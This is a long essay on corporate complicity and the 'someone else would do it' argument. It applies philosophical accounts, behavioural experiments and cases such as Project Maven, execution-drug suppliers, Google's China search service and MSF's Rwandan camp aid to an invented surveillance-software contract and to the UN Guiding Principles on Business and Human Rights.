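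These arguments are persuasive when a large project has many suppliers. If twenty contractors each build a small part of a surveillance system, and each part makes the system slightly more effective, no contractor can claim that it contributed nothing.

Glover's and Parfit's principles are less helpful when a lone supplier has a rival waiting to replace it. Glover restricted his principle to harms that come in degrees. It does not apply where there is a sharp threshold, as in an election that a candidate wins or loses, and the replaceability argument claims that the total harm will not change at all. Parfit defined the group who together do a harm as the smallest group who would have prevented it if they had all acted differently. The ministry could prevent the wrongful searches by itself, by not making them. The software firm could not if a rival is certain to step in, so on a literal reading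 it does not belong to the group.

Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, offers a better way to show that a replaceable supplier is still a cause. He uses the legal NESS test, which counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions that actually occurred. If a motion needs three votes and gets four, no single vote was necessary for the result, but Katz counts each as part of what brought it about. The test applies even more clearly to the software firm. The searches happened because the ministry wanted them, the phone companies handed over records and the firm's tool linked those records to names. Without the tool, the other conditions would not have been enough. The rival's willingness to sell is not part of the set because the rival did nothing.

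A replaceable supplier therefore contributes to the harm, which is all that Lepora and Goodin require for a case to answer. So a firm can't defend itself by saying that it caused nothing, but it can still argue that refusing would have helped nobody. Katz draws the same distinction between contributing to harm and acting wrongly in consumer ethics. He thinks a shopper who buys a slave-made dress from a huge retailer is complicit, but that her tiny contribution doesn't by itself make the purchase wrong all things considered.

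### What if every firm refused?

Glover rejected a common retort to the replaceability argument, "What if everyone said that?" If every capable firm refused, the retort goes, the ministry would have no tool. Following the philosopher David Lyons, Glover argued that the answer depends on how we describe what everyone is supposed to do. "What if every chemist worked on weapons?" sounds alarming, but it leaves out that an equally good chemist would take the job if George didn't. If every chemist took such a job when an equally good chemist would otherwise take it, the result would be no worse than if George alone did. Leaving the other chemists out of the description produces advice that ignores what they will actually do. Glover compared this to a country that disarms because it would be good if all countries did, and is then destroyed.

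Glover put more faith in the effects that a real refusal has on other people. A scientist who turns down weapons work on principle can do something useful instead, makes such work slightly less respectable among colleagues, and can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. He wrote that acts of moral independence help to "create a climate where social pressures are less". He called some of these effects spirals because they build on themselves. When a currency starts to fall, fewer people want it, so it falls further. Similarly, a few refusals might make the next firm more willing to refuse.

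He also considered a scientist who takes the job intending to work as slowly as possible without getting fired. This would delay the weapons, but the scientist would have to deceive colleagues for years, and it is hard to confine that sort of dishonesty to one part of a life. A firm that takes the ministry's contract intending to work slowly would have the same problem and could also be sued.

Glover admitted that these side effects will not always be large enough. If the scientist is obscure, has a big family and can find no other work, nobody will notice the refusal and the family will suffer. Similarly, a small subcontractor that quietly declines to bid probably changes very little, while a well-known company that refuses publicly and explains why may get the attention of its competitors, its customers and their staff.

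Fairness can be another reason to refuse once other firms have begun to do so. A company that sells to the ministry while its competitors give up the income is profiting from their restraint. Glover thought it unfair to stop pushing a car that others are pushing, since they then have to push harder, but saw nothing unfair in skipping a vote when this burdens nobody. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on his paper, responds that people who care about fairness think it matters even when nobody has to work harder. In a boycott the two views will often lead to the same conclusion, because a firm that sells anyway makes the others' sacrifice less effective.

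### Calculating the difference a refusal makes

A supplier's counterfactual contribution is the difference between the harm that occurs with its work and the harm that would have occurred without it. In the invented case, the ministry would make 900 wrongful searches with the firm's tool, or 300 a year. If the firm refuses, the likely rival (80%) would arrive nine months later, leaving 2.25 years for misuse. The expected number of wrongful searches after a refusal is

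0.8 × 300 × 2.25 = 540

The firm's counterfactual contribution is therefore 900 − 540 = 360 searches. Half of these come from the 20% chance that no rival appears (0.2 × 900 = 180), and half from the delay if one does (0.8 × 300 × 0.75 = 180).

The table shows how much the answer depends on the two estimates.

| Chance of a rival | Delay | Expected wrongful searches if the firm refuses | Counterfactual contribution |
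|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 0 | 900 |
| 80% | Nine months | 540 | 360 |
| 100% | Nine months | 675 | 225 |
| 80% | None | 720 | 180 |
| 100% | None | 900 | 0 |

The firm's contribution falls to zero only if a rival is certain to step in and can start immediately. Most suppliers who say "someone else would do it" have shown at best that a rival is likely to do so. If that likelihood is 80%, the firm still adds 360 wrongful searches, or 270 after applying the directors' earlier estimate of a 75% chance of misuse.

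If the firm is replaceable, it can also claim less of the good. There are 29,100 ordinary police searches over three years, but the ministry would make an expected 17,460 of them even if the firm refused, so the firm adds 11,640. It would be inconsistent for the firm to discount the harm because of the rival and then take credit for every murderer the police catch.

#### What the sum leaves out

The calculation assumes that the rival's tool would be equally harmful. Suppliers often say, like George's colleague, that the alternative is worse. If the rival's tool had no log, the ministry would have to make 500 wrongful searches a year with it for the firm's contribution to fall to zero, since 0.8 × 500 × 2.25 = 900. That is two-thirds more than with the firm's own tool. It could happen, but the firm would need evidence that officials pay attention to logs. If the rival's tool often failed to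 find people, it would do less damage, and the firm's contribution would be larger.

With one fewer bidder, the ministry will probably also pay more, and if its budget is fixed it may have to buy a smaller system. The firm's reputation may also help the ministry by reassuring judges, foreign donors, and phone companies that would hesitate to give their records to an unknown vendor.

A public refusal can also set a precedent that makes other firms less likely to accept the contract. Suppose four competitors could build the tool, and each would independently accept with a probability of 33%. The chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.67⁴, or about 80%. If a public refusal lowers each competitor's probability to 25%, the chance of a replacement falls to 68%, and the firm's counterfactual contribution rises from 360 searches to about 440. But a refusal could backfire by advertising the opportunity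 to a firm that had not thought of bidding.

Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, criticises simple sums of this kind because they include only the first step in a chain of replacements. When one person takes another's place, somebody else fills the place they left, and so on. If the software firm wins the ministry's contract, the rival's engineers are free to build a tool for a different government during the three years they would otherwise have spent on the ministry's.

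It also stops after three years. If the ministry would use such a tool indefinitely, a nine-month delay permanently prevents 225 wrongful searches. If the ministry would instead stop at the end of a three-year contract with the rival, the delay only postpones the searches.

Finally, comparing total harm leaves out who gets hurt. MacAskill argues that a careful engineer could take a job in the oil industry and give away her salary without making anyone worse off, because carbon dioxide affects everyone and her replacement would have emitted at least as much. He accepts that this reasoning does not extend to a financial trader, whose trades hurt different people from those a replacement would have hurt. The software firm is like the trader, because its decision affects what happens to particular people. If the firm had refused, a reporter whom the police found in the second month would have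 been safe until at least the tenth, and by then she might have left the country.

### How people behave when others can replace them

Falk and colleagues tested the effect of replaceability on 252 people, mostly students, in Bonn. Participants who decided alone could take €10, in which case a healthy young mouse would die, or take nothing and let it live. They first watched a video of mice dying in gas. Other participants decided simultaneously in groups of eight, with eight mice at stake. Anyone who chose to kill received €10, and if even one person in the group did so, all eight mice died. (The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would have died without the experiment, which participants learned afterwards.)

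Of the people who decided alone, 46.0% chose to kill a mouse. In the groups, 58.6% chose to kill, even though a person whose choice turned out to be decisive would kill eight mice instead of one. The share of mice that died rose far more, from just under half to all of them.

The researchers also asked each group member how likely it was that all seven others had chosen to spare the mice, the only case in which that member's choice would matter. The less likely people thought this was, the more often they chose to kill. Still, about 18% of those who were certain their choice would make no difference refused the money.

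A second experiment replaced the mice with a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer. Selfish choices rose from 39.7% among people deciding alone to 58.3% in groups, and no group saved its donation. When participants unexpectedly had to choose again, selfishness rose by another 12.5 percentage points in the groups but hardly changed among people deciding alone. In a version where group members chose in turn and saw earlier choices, 72.1% took the money. Once one person had destroyed the donation, almost everyone who followed took the money.

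In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman studied a setting closer to commerce. Five buyers and five sellers traded for small profits, and each trade cancelled a €1.50 donation to UNICEF for measles vaccine. The profit per trade shrank as trading went on, until a buyer and seller had only 20 cents to share. Each trader could trade one unit in the first market and up to three in the second, so anyone who abstained reduced the total number of trades. In the third, any trader could serve the entire market, so abstaining achieved nothing as long as others were willing to trade.

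Trading volume in the first two markets was 75.5% and 78.3% of what completely selfish traders would have reached, and in the third it was 99%. Many people contributed to the third market's high volume, not just a ruthless few. About 83% of its participants tried to make the least profitable trades, compared with 16% in the single-unit market. When the researchers filled a market only with people of middling moral concern, volume still reached 99.8%. Traders also became more active after learning that many people had been active in an earlier session, which suggests that beliefs about others drove their behaviour.

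Participants still recognised the norm they had broken. Asked afterwards, they rated cancelling a donation for €1 as somewhat inappropriate on average, and the rating was about the same whichever market they had been in. The evidence on the replacement excuse is mixed, however. According to Ziegler and colleagues, Bartling and Özdemir (2017), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, found that people did not use the excuse where a social norm classed the selfish act as immoral.

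The most useful lesson for a supplier from the 80% is that a rival may be willing to step in only because it expects others to. Five firms could all dislike the ministry's contract, yet each bid for it on the grounds that the other four will. The experiments also suggest that excuses are most tempting in markets like software, where one vendor can serve any number of clients. But the participants were anonymous students playing for small sums, while companies have reputations to protect, and boards and staff who may object.

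None of this can show whether the replaceability argument is sound. In the charity experiment, some people see that somebody has already destroyed the donation. For them, taking the €10 is harmless and refusing it is a waste if an act is wrong only when it makes things worse, but taking it is wrong if joining in is wrong in itself. People would make the same choices whichever view is correct, and their opinions about what is appropriate would not settle the question either.

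### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to apply machine learning to military intelligence, beginning with drone video, and Google was one of its contractors. Thousands of Google employees objected when they found out, and some resigned, according to In These Times' *AI’s Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*. Their open letter asked the company to cancel the project and promise never to build "warfare technology". In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract, which ran until March 2019. It also published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

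Palantir, an American data-analysis company, had taken over the work by the end of 2019. Maven has since grown from a tool for labelling drone footage into the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence. It helps officers select targets. An official at US Central Command said in February 2024 that Maven had helped find targets for American air strikes in the Middle East. In 2025 NATO bought a version, and the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract to nearly $1.3 billion.

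This is good evidence of substitution. A willing company took Google's place after a gap of nine months at most, and there may have been no gap, since Maven had other contractors throughout. It is harder to tell whether Google's exit slowed the project, because nobody can observe how Maven would have developed with Google's engineers. The Pentagon might have had better software sooner, or Google's hesitant managers might have held the project back, in which case the refusal handed the work to a more enthusiastic supplier, as George's colleague predicted.

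The precedent also had mixed results. Google's employees showed that staff could force a large company out of a military contract, and later campaigns at Google, Amazon and Microsoft have tried to do the same. But any spiral the refusal started was weak. Google accepted a share of a Pentagon cloud-computing contract in 2022, and in February 2025 it dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

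Google at least stopped doing the work. A company that instead sells the unit responsible, as Capgemini decided to do with its US unit, may simply pass the same staff and contracts to a new owner without delaying the work.

### Drug makers and American executions

American states that execute prisoners by lethal injection long relied on the anaesthetic sodium thiopental. Hospira, its only American manufacturer, stopped making the drug in January 2011. The company had planned to move production to Italy, but the Italian authorities wanted a guarantee that the drug would not be used in executions, and Hospira could not give one.

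States were already switching to pentobarbital, a sedative that the Danish company Lundbeck sold to treat epilepsy. In July 2011 Lundbeck stopped its distributors from supplying prisons that carried out executions. The EU tightened its export controls on such drugs that December, and other manufacturers imposed their own restrictions. When Pfizer joined them in 2016, states could no longer openly buy execution drugs from any federally approved manufacturer.

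The states looked for substitutes. Some bought pentobarbital from compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order, and passed laws to keep the sellers' names secret. Others used midazolam, a weaker sedative, and several of those executions went badly. Joseph Wood took almost two hours to die in Arizona in 2014. Alabama began executing prisoners with nitrogen gas in 2024.

South Carolina executed nobody between May 2011 and September 2024, mainly because officials could not obtain the drugs. In 2023 its legislature agreed to hide suppliers' identities, and within months the state had bought pentobarbital. The suppliers' refusals only delayed executions, but some prisoners lived years longer as a result, and a few left death row because courts overturned their sentences or they died of other causes.

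The national figures are harder to interpret. States and the federal government carried out 46 executions in 2010, 20 in 2016 and 11 in 2021, but more than 40 in 2025. The shortage probably contributed to the fall, but executions had been declining since 1999, when there were 98, as juries imposed fewer death sentences, and the pandemic interrupted them in 2020 and 2021. The recent rise came largely from Florida, whose governor signed a record number of death warrants, so a determined government could evidently find the means to carry out executions.

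The drug makers seem to have caused far more delay than Google did, probably largely because the products differ. Few companies made the drugs, stocks expired, and manufacturers could control their distributors. Almost the whole industry refused, and European governments supported it. The Pentagon needed only one capable software company, and software doesn't expire or run out. But the drug makers' refusals also did harm that Google's did not obviously do, because some prisoners died more painfully from the substitute drugs.

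The invented software firm's position is more like Google's. Its directors should not expect a refusal to delay the ministry by thirteen years, and even nine months may be optimistic if several vendors already sell similar tools. They could expect a longer delay if only one or two companies knew how to link phone records to an identity register, or if the rivals needed export licences that their governments were unlikely to grant.

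## Deciding whether a contribution can be justified

Lepora and Goodin allow that a firm may have a good enough reason to do work that would make a harm worse. Hugo Slim's review, *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, gives the example of Oskar Schindler, a German industrialist who consorted with Nazis and contributed to the war effort while protecting Jews from the Holocaust. His contribution would count against him under the blame formula, which does not include the lives he saved.

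Brenkert's *Google, Human Rights, and Moral Compromise* separates the question of whether an act is wrong considered by itself from the question of whether it is wrong once we take everything else into account. A company's critics often treat the two as one. A supplier that answers yes to the first question still has to answer the second. It may argue that the project as a whole is legitimate, that taking part reduces the harm, that elected governments should make such decisions, or that refusing would be a failure of duty.

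### Legitimate projects that do some wrong

Every large police force makes some wrongful arrests, and every army at war kills people it had no right to kill. If suppliers could serve only institutions that did no wrong, nobody could sell radios to the police, and the people who depend on the police would be less safe. A radio company can reasonably say that it supports policing without supporting everything police officers do.

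This argument works best when the wrong is a failure that the institution tries to prevent. If officers beat a suspect and the force prosecutes them, the beating goes against the project that the radio company supports. But if the force has a unit whose job is to monitor reporters, that monitoring is policy, and the murder squad's good work does not make it legitimate. Similarly, a country's right to repel an invasion doesn't entitle it to starve a besieged town, and a firm that supplies the siege cannot excuse itself on the grounds that it also helps to guard the border.

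It also matters whether the good part of the project depends on the bad part. An air force may be unable to destroy an arms factory without endangering people who live nearby, but the police can catch murderers without tracking journalists. When a client could easily stop the wrong and keep the benefit, the benefit is a much stronger reason to support a reformed version of the project than to support the project as it stands.

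People who suffer the wrong can also complain that they bear more of the risk and get less of the benefit. Most of us accept a small risk of wrongful arrest in return for police protection, which seems fair if everyone has roughly the same risk and protection. A reporter in a country that persecutes reporters faces a much higher risk, and she may get less protection because she is afraid to call the police when someone burgles her flat.

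### Taking part to reduce the harm

Google defended its search service in China partly by arguing that Chinese users would be better off with it. The company had offered a Chinese-language search engine from servers abroad since 2000, but in 2002 the Chinese government began blocking and slowing it. By 2005 Google had less than 30 per cent of the market, while its Chinese rival Baidu had nearly half. In January 2006 Google launched google.cn, which ran on servers inside China and left out results that the government would find objectionable. Officials gave Google no list of banned terms, so its staff worked out for themselves what to block.

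Google admitted that filtering compromised its mission, but said that failing to offer search to a fifth of the world's population would do so "far more severely" (quoted in Monge, 2014, *Institutionally Driven Moral Conflicts and Managerial Action*).

Brenkert finds this defence inadequate because it treats all information alike. More pages about picnics on Tiananmen Square do not make up for a missing page about the 1989 massacre there. He also points out that if only the amount of information mattered, Google's founders would have had nothing to regret, yet they said they had compromised their values.

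#### Brenkert's account of moral compromise

Brenkert argues that a search engine does not normally violate anyone's right to information by choosing to leave out some pages, because users can look elsewhere. But Google was filtering as part of a government scheme that covered every search engine in the country. Brenkert calls this "obedient complicity", in which a company follows laws that support a government's violation of human rights. He does not think it matters that the censorship would have been much the same without Google.

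Brenkert nevertheless argues that Google may have been permitted to do it. Google could not tell whether censorship would ease, could not delay the decision much longer, had conflicting responsibilities, and was vulnerable to the actions of the government and its competitors. In such circumstances, he allows a company to violate one of its principles to uphold others, if the compromise passes four tests.

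| Test | What it asks | Brenkert's answer for Google |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Does the compromise disadvantage firms that keep to the principle? Would keeping to it demand too much? | All of Google's competitors were filtering, and staying out could have damaged it significantly |
| Harm | How grave, widespread and lasting is the violation, and does the firm add to it? | It threatened nobody's life directly, and the government was already blocking the information |
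| Integrity | Did the firm decide carefully and openly, and protect its other core values? | It did not decide casually, and it still served its aim of spreading information |
| Mitigation | Has the firm tried to reduce the violation? | It told users when it removed results, and offered no email or blogs whose private data officials could demand |

The fairness test seems too easy to pass. Brenkert assumes that staying out of China would have significantly harmed Google, but he also reports that Sergey Brin, one of its founders, did not expect much profit there for years. Google closed its service there in 2010, and its parent company still became one of the most valuable in the world. Nobody could have been sure of that in 2006, but losing a large market is much less than the self-destructive sacrifice that Brenkert says morality does not usually require.

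Google also did less to mitigate the violation than it could have. EFF, an American digital rights group, pointed out that when Google removed links in other countries, it filed details with a public archive that EFF helped to run, but the list for China was secret. Brenkert himself suggested that Google should publish the terms it filtered and work with other internet companies on a common code of conduct.

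Brenkert concludes that Google was permitted but not obliged to filter, and that it was still guilty of violating a right. Its critics were therefore entitled to keep complaining, and Google would have had to stop filtering if circumstances changed enough.

#### Monge's two conditions

Monge doubts that a fully justified act can also be wrong. She borrows an example from the philosopher Philippa Foot, in which someone breaks a promise to meet a friend to drive an injured person to hospital. The driver may be sorry that the friend had to wait, but has done nothing wrong. Monge argues that a manager's duties to a company have moral limits, just as promises do. A manager who refuses to violate human rights for the sake of growth has not failed in any duty. So if Google itself had been violating human rights, its responsibilities to shareholders could not have justified the violations.

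She argues that Google was instead helping the Chinese government to violate them. She considers such help objectionable but sometimes permissible, and sets two conditions. Managers must intend to minimise the company's complicity and act on that intention, which will often mean working to change the conditions that make it complicit. They must also tell the company's stakeholders that important interests are at risk and that the company is committed to minimising its complicity. A company that only wants to protect its market share fails the first condition, even if it intends no harm.

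Google's decision to keep email and blogs out of China counts towards the first condition, and its public explanation counts towards the second. The secret list counts against it on both. It is also unclear how much Google did to change Chinese censorship, rather than just hoping it would change.

One difficulty is that two companies might take the same steps, one from principle and the other to avoid bad publicity. Monge replies that the second company would probably do less, and that its managers have worse characters. Both points are plausible, but a company's good motives do not help a Chinese user who cannot find a page it has hidden. Monge also considers a company that sells instruments of torture while criticising torture and making its products less painful. This company might meet both conditions, and she answers that the conditions are necessary but may not be sufficient. An assessor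 therefore still needs something like Brenkert's harm test to decide which wrongs are too grave to assist.

Google's case for staying in China weakened with time. In January 2010 Google announced that it might leave, citing a cyberattack and growing restrictions on speech. According to news reports that Monge cites, Brin argued for ending the service, while the chief executive, Eric Schmidt, wanted to stay and push for change over the long term. In March, Google stopped filtering and redirected users to its Hong Kong site. Schmidt's hope had been a respectable reason to enter in 2006, but four years later he needed evidence that Google's presence was helping.

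Human Rights in China's *On Google's Reported Plan to Work with Chinese Censors* (2018) responded to news that Google was building another censored search service, which would filter terms including "human rights" and "democracy". Google later said it had dropped the project. To justify the project, the company would have had to explain why filtering would do more good than it had the first time.

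#### Aid to the Rwandan refugee camps

Aid agencies faced a harder version of this choice in 1994, in camps controlled by the perpetrators of the Rwandan genocide. *Rwandan Refugee Camps in Zaire and Tanzania 1994-1995* (2026), from the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), describes Benaco, a camp in Tanzania where MSF ran clinics. Camp leaders drew up the food distribution lists and put the population at 340,000. MSF's vaccination figures suggested 200,000 to 220,000, so the lists included at least 120,000 people who were not there. The leaders sold the surplus food. They also chose the 300 Rwandans whom the UN refugee agency hired as guards.

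In June 1994 several thousand refugees armed with clubs and machetes forced officials to let a suspected organiser of the genocide stay in the camp. The agencies responded with a "humanitarian strike". MSF kept its international staff out for a week longer than the other agencies, while its Rwandan staff kept working. Its French section demanded a neutral police force, a proper census, smaller camps and the removal of leaders responsible for genocide. The strike brought several improvements, but it did not break the leaders' control.

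The following month cholera broke out in the camps in Zaire. Lepora and Goodin think that medical and logistical support was justified at the height of the epidemic, even though it strengthened the militias, because the benefit outweighed the wrong. MSF's sections disagreed about what to do once the epidemic was over. Binet (2026) recounts in *Rwandan Refugee Camps in Zaire and Tanzania 1994-1995* that in November aid organisations unsuccessfully asked the UN Security Council for an international force to separate the refugees from the killers. The French section left Zaire that month and Tanzania in December, and said publicly that it would not help the perpetrators of genocide to gain legitimacy and power. The Belgian, Dutch and Spanish sections stayed because the refugees still needed help and they thought more could be done to weaken the leaders' control.

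The French section had some evidence that the emergency had passed. Its coordinator in Tanzania put malnutrition at 2 to 4 per cent among the refugees, compared with about 7 per cent among local people, according to The Moscow Times' *Charity Quits Camps*. The section also proved right about the prospects for reform, as the Belgian and Dutch sections decided in July 1995 to end their programmes too because the situation had not improved. But the French decision was probably easier to defend because other sections stayed. If every agency had left at once, many sick people who had killed nobody would have been left without a doctor.

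Most suppliers have a weaker case than any of these agencies. The agencies' aid reached people whom the camp leaders were abusing, whereas a surveillance tool doesn't help the journalists it is used to find. The agencies also had no profit to protect by staying. A supplier that claims to be reducing harm should be able to identify who is better off because of its work and say what evidence would persuade it to leave.

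### Leaving the decision to elected governments

Some suppliers argue that moral decisions about public policy are not theirs to make. Voters can remove a government that misuses its powers, but not a company's directors. If a few software firms could decide which wars an army fights or which laws the police enforce, unelected executives would have a great deal of power. People who dislike a government may welcome a firm's refusal to serve it, but they might be less pleased if a firm refused to serve a government they had voted for. The same worry applies to a firm that sells to the army but limits by contract what the army may do.

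The worry that a firm can veto government policy by declining a contract is most serious when only one firm can supply what the government needs. Otherwise, refusing is much less than a veto, because the government can hire another firm, do the work itself or pass a law that compels companies to help. In the United States, for example, the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to put defence orders first. If the legislature has not compelled firms to supply, each firm is responsible for its decision whether to do so.

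Elections also give no say to many of the people whom government projects hurt. Civilians being bombed by another country did not vote for its government. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’* that Palantir won a $30 million contract in 2025 to build ImmigrationOS, a system that identifies noncitizens and tracks deportations. Noncitizens cannot vote in American federal elections, so Palantir cannot justify its work to the people being deported by saying that they had a fair chance to vote against it, though this does not show that every deportation is unjust.

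Some wrongs also undermine the authority that the supplier is relying on. A government that tracks reporters and organisers makes it harder for voters to learn what it has done and to campaign against it, so its election victory is a poor reason for a supplier to help with the tracking.

Suppliers should still defer to elected governments on many things. A consultancy that disagrees with a tax rate has no good reason to refuse to build the tax office's website, and officials may know more than the firm about a military threat. But deference is much less reasonable when the project violates basic rights. Google could not have defended its work in China by citing deference to an elected government, because nobody had elected the government there. It could appeal only to the law, and Brenkert replies that a legal requirement does not make an act just. He notes that people would have considered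 a company complicit for following South Africa's apartheid rules.

### A duty to supply

In *The Technological Republic* (2025), Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, and its head of corporate affairs, Nicholas Zamiska, argue that staying out of defence work is itself a failure. They write that Silicon Valley's engineering elite has "an affirmative obligation to participate in the defense of the nation".

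Karp and Zamiska argue partly from history. The US government began funding research into rockets, satellites and the forerunners of artificial intelligence in the 1940s, and for a time after the Second World War Santa Clara County in California produced all of the US Navy's ballistic missiles. They think the technology industry has forgotten this and now devotes its talent to advertising, shopping and social media. They add that Silicon Valley could not have risen without the protection of individual rights that developed in the West, which its engineers should help to defend. They say that "purity comes at a cost" in reply to those who would rather keep business and government apart.

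Refusing to contribute can also harm people. If a democracy loses a war because its best engineers would not help, people may lose their freedom or their lives.

Even if the software industry owes the American public a debt, that does not determine how the industry should repay it. Engineers also pay taxes, and few people think chemists owe the army a weapon because public money helped to create the pharmaceutical industry. Nor does the debt justify harming bystanders in other countries, since no one can repay a debt by injuring a third party. Palantir's summary of the book, published in April 2026, suggests that the United States should consider giving up its all-volunteer military so that everyone shares the risk of war. People abroad already share that risk, and they have even less say than American conscripts would.

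Palantir also argues that AI weapons will be built anyway. *Palantir faces criticism after publishing ideological manifesto* (Gülen, 2026) quotes the company as saying that what matters is "who will build them and for what purpose". This applies the replaceability argument to countries, where it is more persuasive than in most sales pitches because a rival state may really build and use the weapon. But if purpose matters, the supplier has reason to investigate it, since a missile that shoots down bombers and software that picks targets for an unjust invasion might both be called defence. Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, observed that Palantir's stated ideology is closely tied to its commercial interests. Those interests don't make the argument wrong, but they are a reason to seek a second opinion from someone with no financial stake.

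Absolute pacifists reject the duty entirely, since they hold that killing in war is always wrong and that no debt could oblige an engineer to help with it. Most people find this too strong, because it would forbid a country to fight off an invader. Karp and Zamiska could add that other people risk their lives to protect pacifists. That is a fair complaint against someone who contributes nothing, but many democracies have let conscientious objectors do civilian service instead of fighting, and an engineer could likewise work on medicine or flood defences.

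A more moderate pacifist accepts that a war could be just in principle, but thinks that modern wars kill so many civilians, and governments so often mislead people about them, that nobody should promise in advance to arm one. This objection applies especially to suppliers, because a soldier usually knows which war she is being sent to, while an engineer's weapon may be used twenty years later by a government she would never have helped. The objection makes a general duty to supply weapons hard to accept, but it does not rule out all weapons work, since a firm that sells air-defence missiles to a country under attack has a good idea of how they will be used.

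This duty also conflicts somewhat with the argument for deferring to governments. Karp and Zamiska want engineers to help decide what their country's values are, and criticise business leaders who avoid current moral debates. Engineers who take that advice will sometimes conclude that a particular contract betrays those values, and it would be inconsistent to tell them then that the question is not their concern.

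### The ministry's search tool

In the invented case, 9,700 of the ministry's 10,000 searches a year are ordinary police work, and the other 300 target journalists and organisers. The directors might conclude that the tool must be worth supplying because it is used properly 97 per cent of the time.

However, the ratio counts searches, and what matters is their effect on people. Suppose, again using invented figures, that 2 per cent of the ordinary searches lead police to a dangerous person they would otherwise have missed, and that half of the wrongful searches imprison someone who would otherwise have stayed free. Each year the tool then helps to catch 194 dangerous people and to imprison 150 innocent ones. The ministry could also improve the ratio without helping anybody. If it ran another 10,000 searches for people with unpaid parking fines, the wrongful share would fall from 3 per cent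 to 1.5 per cent, but the same number of journalists would go to prison.

Even 194 against 150 would not settle whether supplying the ministry is justified, because the ministry could make the 9,700 searches without the other 300. The police could still look for murderers if an independent judge had to approve each search. If the ministry accepts such a check, the firm has a much better case for supplying it. If the ministry refuses, that suggests it values the 300 searches too.

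The remaining justifications do little to help the firm. Its log reduces harm only if someone outside the ministry reads it and can act on what it shows. An election cannot authorise the ministry to hunt the people who report on it. Tracking organisers does not defend the nation, and a foreign firm would owe this country no debt anyway. The directors should turn down the contract as it stands, though they could reasonably sign a version in which the judge's approval was real.

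## Applying the international standards for business

If the directors sign the ministry's contract after all, they will need to know what the firm owes the people the police search for. The usual standard is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which Ruggie drafted and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. They cover all internationally recognised human rights and apply to companies of every size. Under the UN's commentary, a company's responsibility exists "over and above compliance with national laws", so the firm could not excuse its conduct by citing a local law that lets the police track anyone they like.

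### Causing, contributing and being directly linked

Principle 13 distinguishes three ways a company can be involved in harm, and Principle 19 sets out what it should do about each. The appropriate response depends largely on leverage, a supplier's power to change what its client does. The principles do not define the three types of involvement, so the table also draws on a 2017 note from the UN human rights office, OHCHR.

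| Involvement | Meaning | What the company should do | Does it have to help repair the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causing | Its own conduct is enough to produce the harm | Stop or prevent the harm | Yes |
| Contributing | Its conduct makes it more likely that someone else will do the harm | Stop contributing, and use its leverage to reduce any harm that remains | Yes, for its share |
| Directly linked | A client does the harm, and the harm is connected to the company's product or service, but the company has not contributed | Use its leverage, try to gain more, and consider leaving if that fails | No, though it may choose to |

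These categories determine what a company owes. The International Commission of Jurists panel's terms (enabling, exacerbating and facilitating) describe what difference its help made.

For the software firm, repairing the harm might mean paying a jailed reporter's legal costs or giving her lawyer the search log. OHCHR adds that a contributor's payment should match its share of the responsibility, and that the client remains responsible for its own share. If the supplier paid for everything, the client would have a reason not to pay.

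Under Principle 17, companies should carry out human rights due diligence, which means assessing actual and possible harm to people, acting on what they find, checking whether the action worked, and telling others what they did. They should start while negotiating the contract and continue as circumstances change. They should also consult the people who may be harmed. When the client is unlikely to arrange this, as with a ministry that persecutes journalists, the United Nations suggests consulting human rights defenders and independent experts instead.

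A company that has too little leverage, and cannot get more, should consider ending the relationship, after weighing the harm that leaving might do. The commentary makes some allowance for a "crucial" relationship, one that provides an essential product or service with no reasonable alternative source. A factory's only supplier of a component fits that description much better than a client who pays well, so the software firm would struggle to call the ministry crucial just because of the fee.

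### When doing nothing becomes contributing

Most suppliers would rather be classed as linked to a harm than as contributing to it, because a linked company owes the victims no remedy. In a January 2017 discussion paper, the Thun Group, an informal group of large banks including Barclays, Deutsche Bank and UBS, proposed a reading of the standards that would have put nearly all lending in the linked category. The group argued that a bank would generally not cause or contribute to harm from a client's operations, because that harm does not arise from the bank's own activities. In its view, careless checks on a client might lead a bank to a bad decision but would not make it responsible for what the client did.

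Ruggie (2017), in *Comments on Thun Group of Banks Discussion Paper*, replied that the principles gave no basis for this. He described a continuum between contributing to harm and being linked to it. A company's place on it depends on how far the company enabled, encouraged or motivated the harm, how far it knew or should have known about it, and the quality of its efforts to reduce it. He gave the example of a bank that makes a general loan to a private prison company accused of severe abuses. If the bank neither investigated in depth nor imposed strict conditions, it would be contributing to the abuses, even if the loan paid for no particular prison.

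OHCHR reached a similar conclusion that June, in answer to questions from the campaign group BankTrack. It treated a bank's decisions about clients as part of the bank's own activities. A bank that finances an infrastructure project contributes to forced displacement if it knew or should have known of a clear risk and did nothing to make its client reduce it. If workers are injured because a client broke safety rules it had agreed to, the bank is only linked to the injuries, but it should use its leverage once it finds out. If it keeps failing to take reasonable steps, such as raising the problem with the client's board, enlisting other lenders or making further money conditional on change, it could eventually become a contributor.

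Another of OHCHR's examples applies directly to consultancies. A bank may be contributing to harm if it advises a client to cut costs in a way that makes the client's project much more likely to destroy local people's livelihoods. The advice itself encourages the harm, so whether the bank is contributing doesn't depend on how it responds afterward.

The Thun Group of Banks' *Paper on the Implications of UN Guiding Principles 13b & 17* (December 2017) conceded that financial services could amount to contribution "under exceptional circumstances", though it still dealt only with linkage. BankTrack welcomed the clarification but said that the central problem remained.

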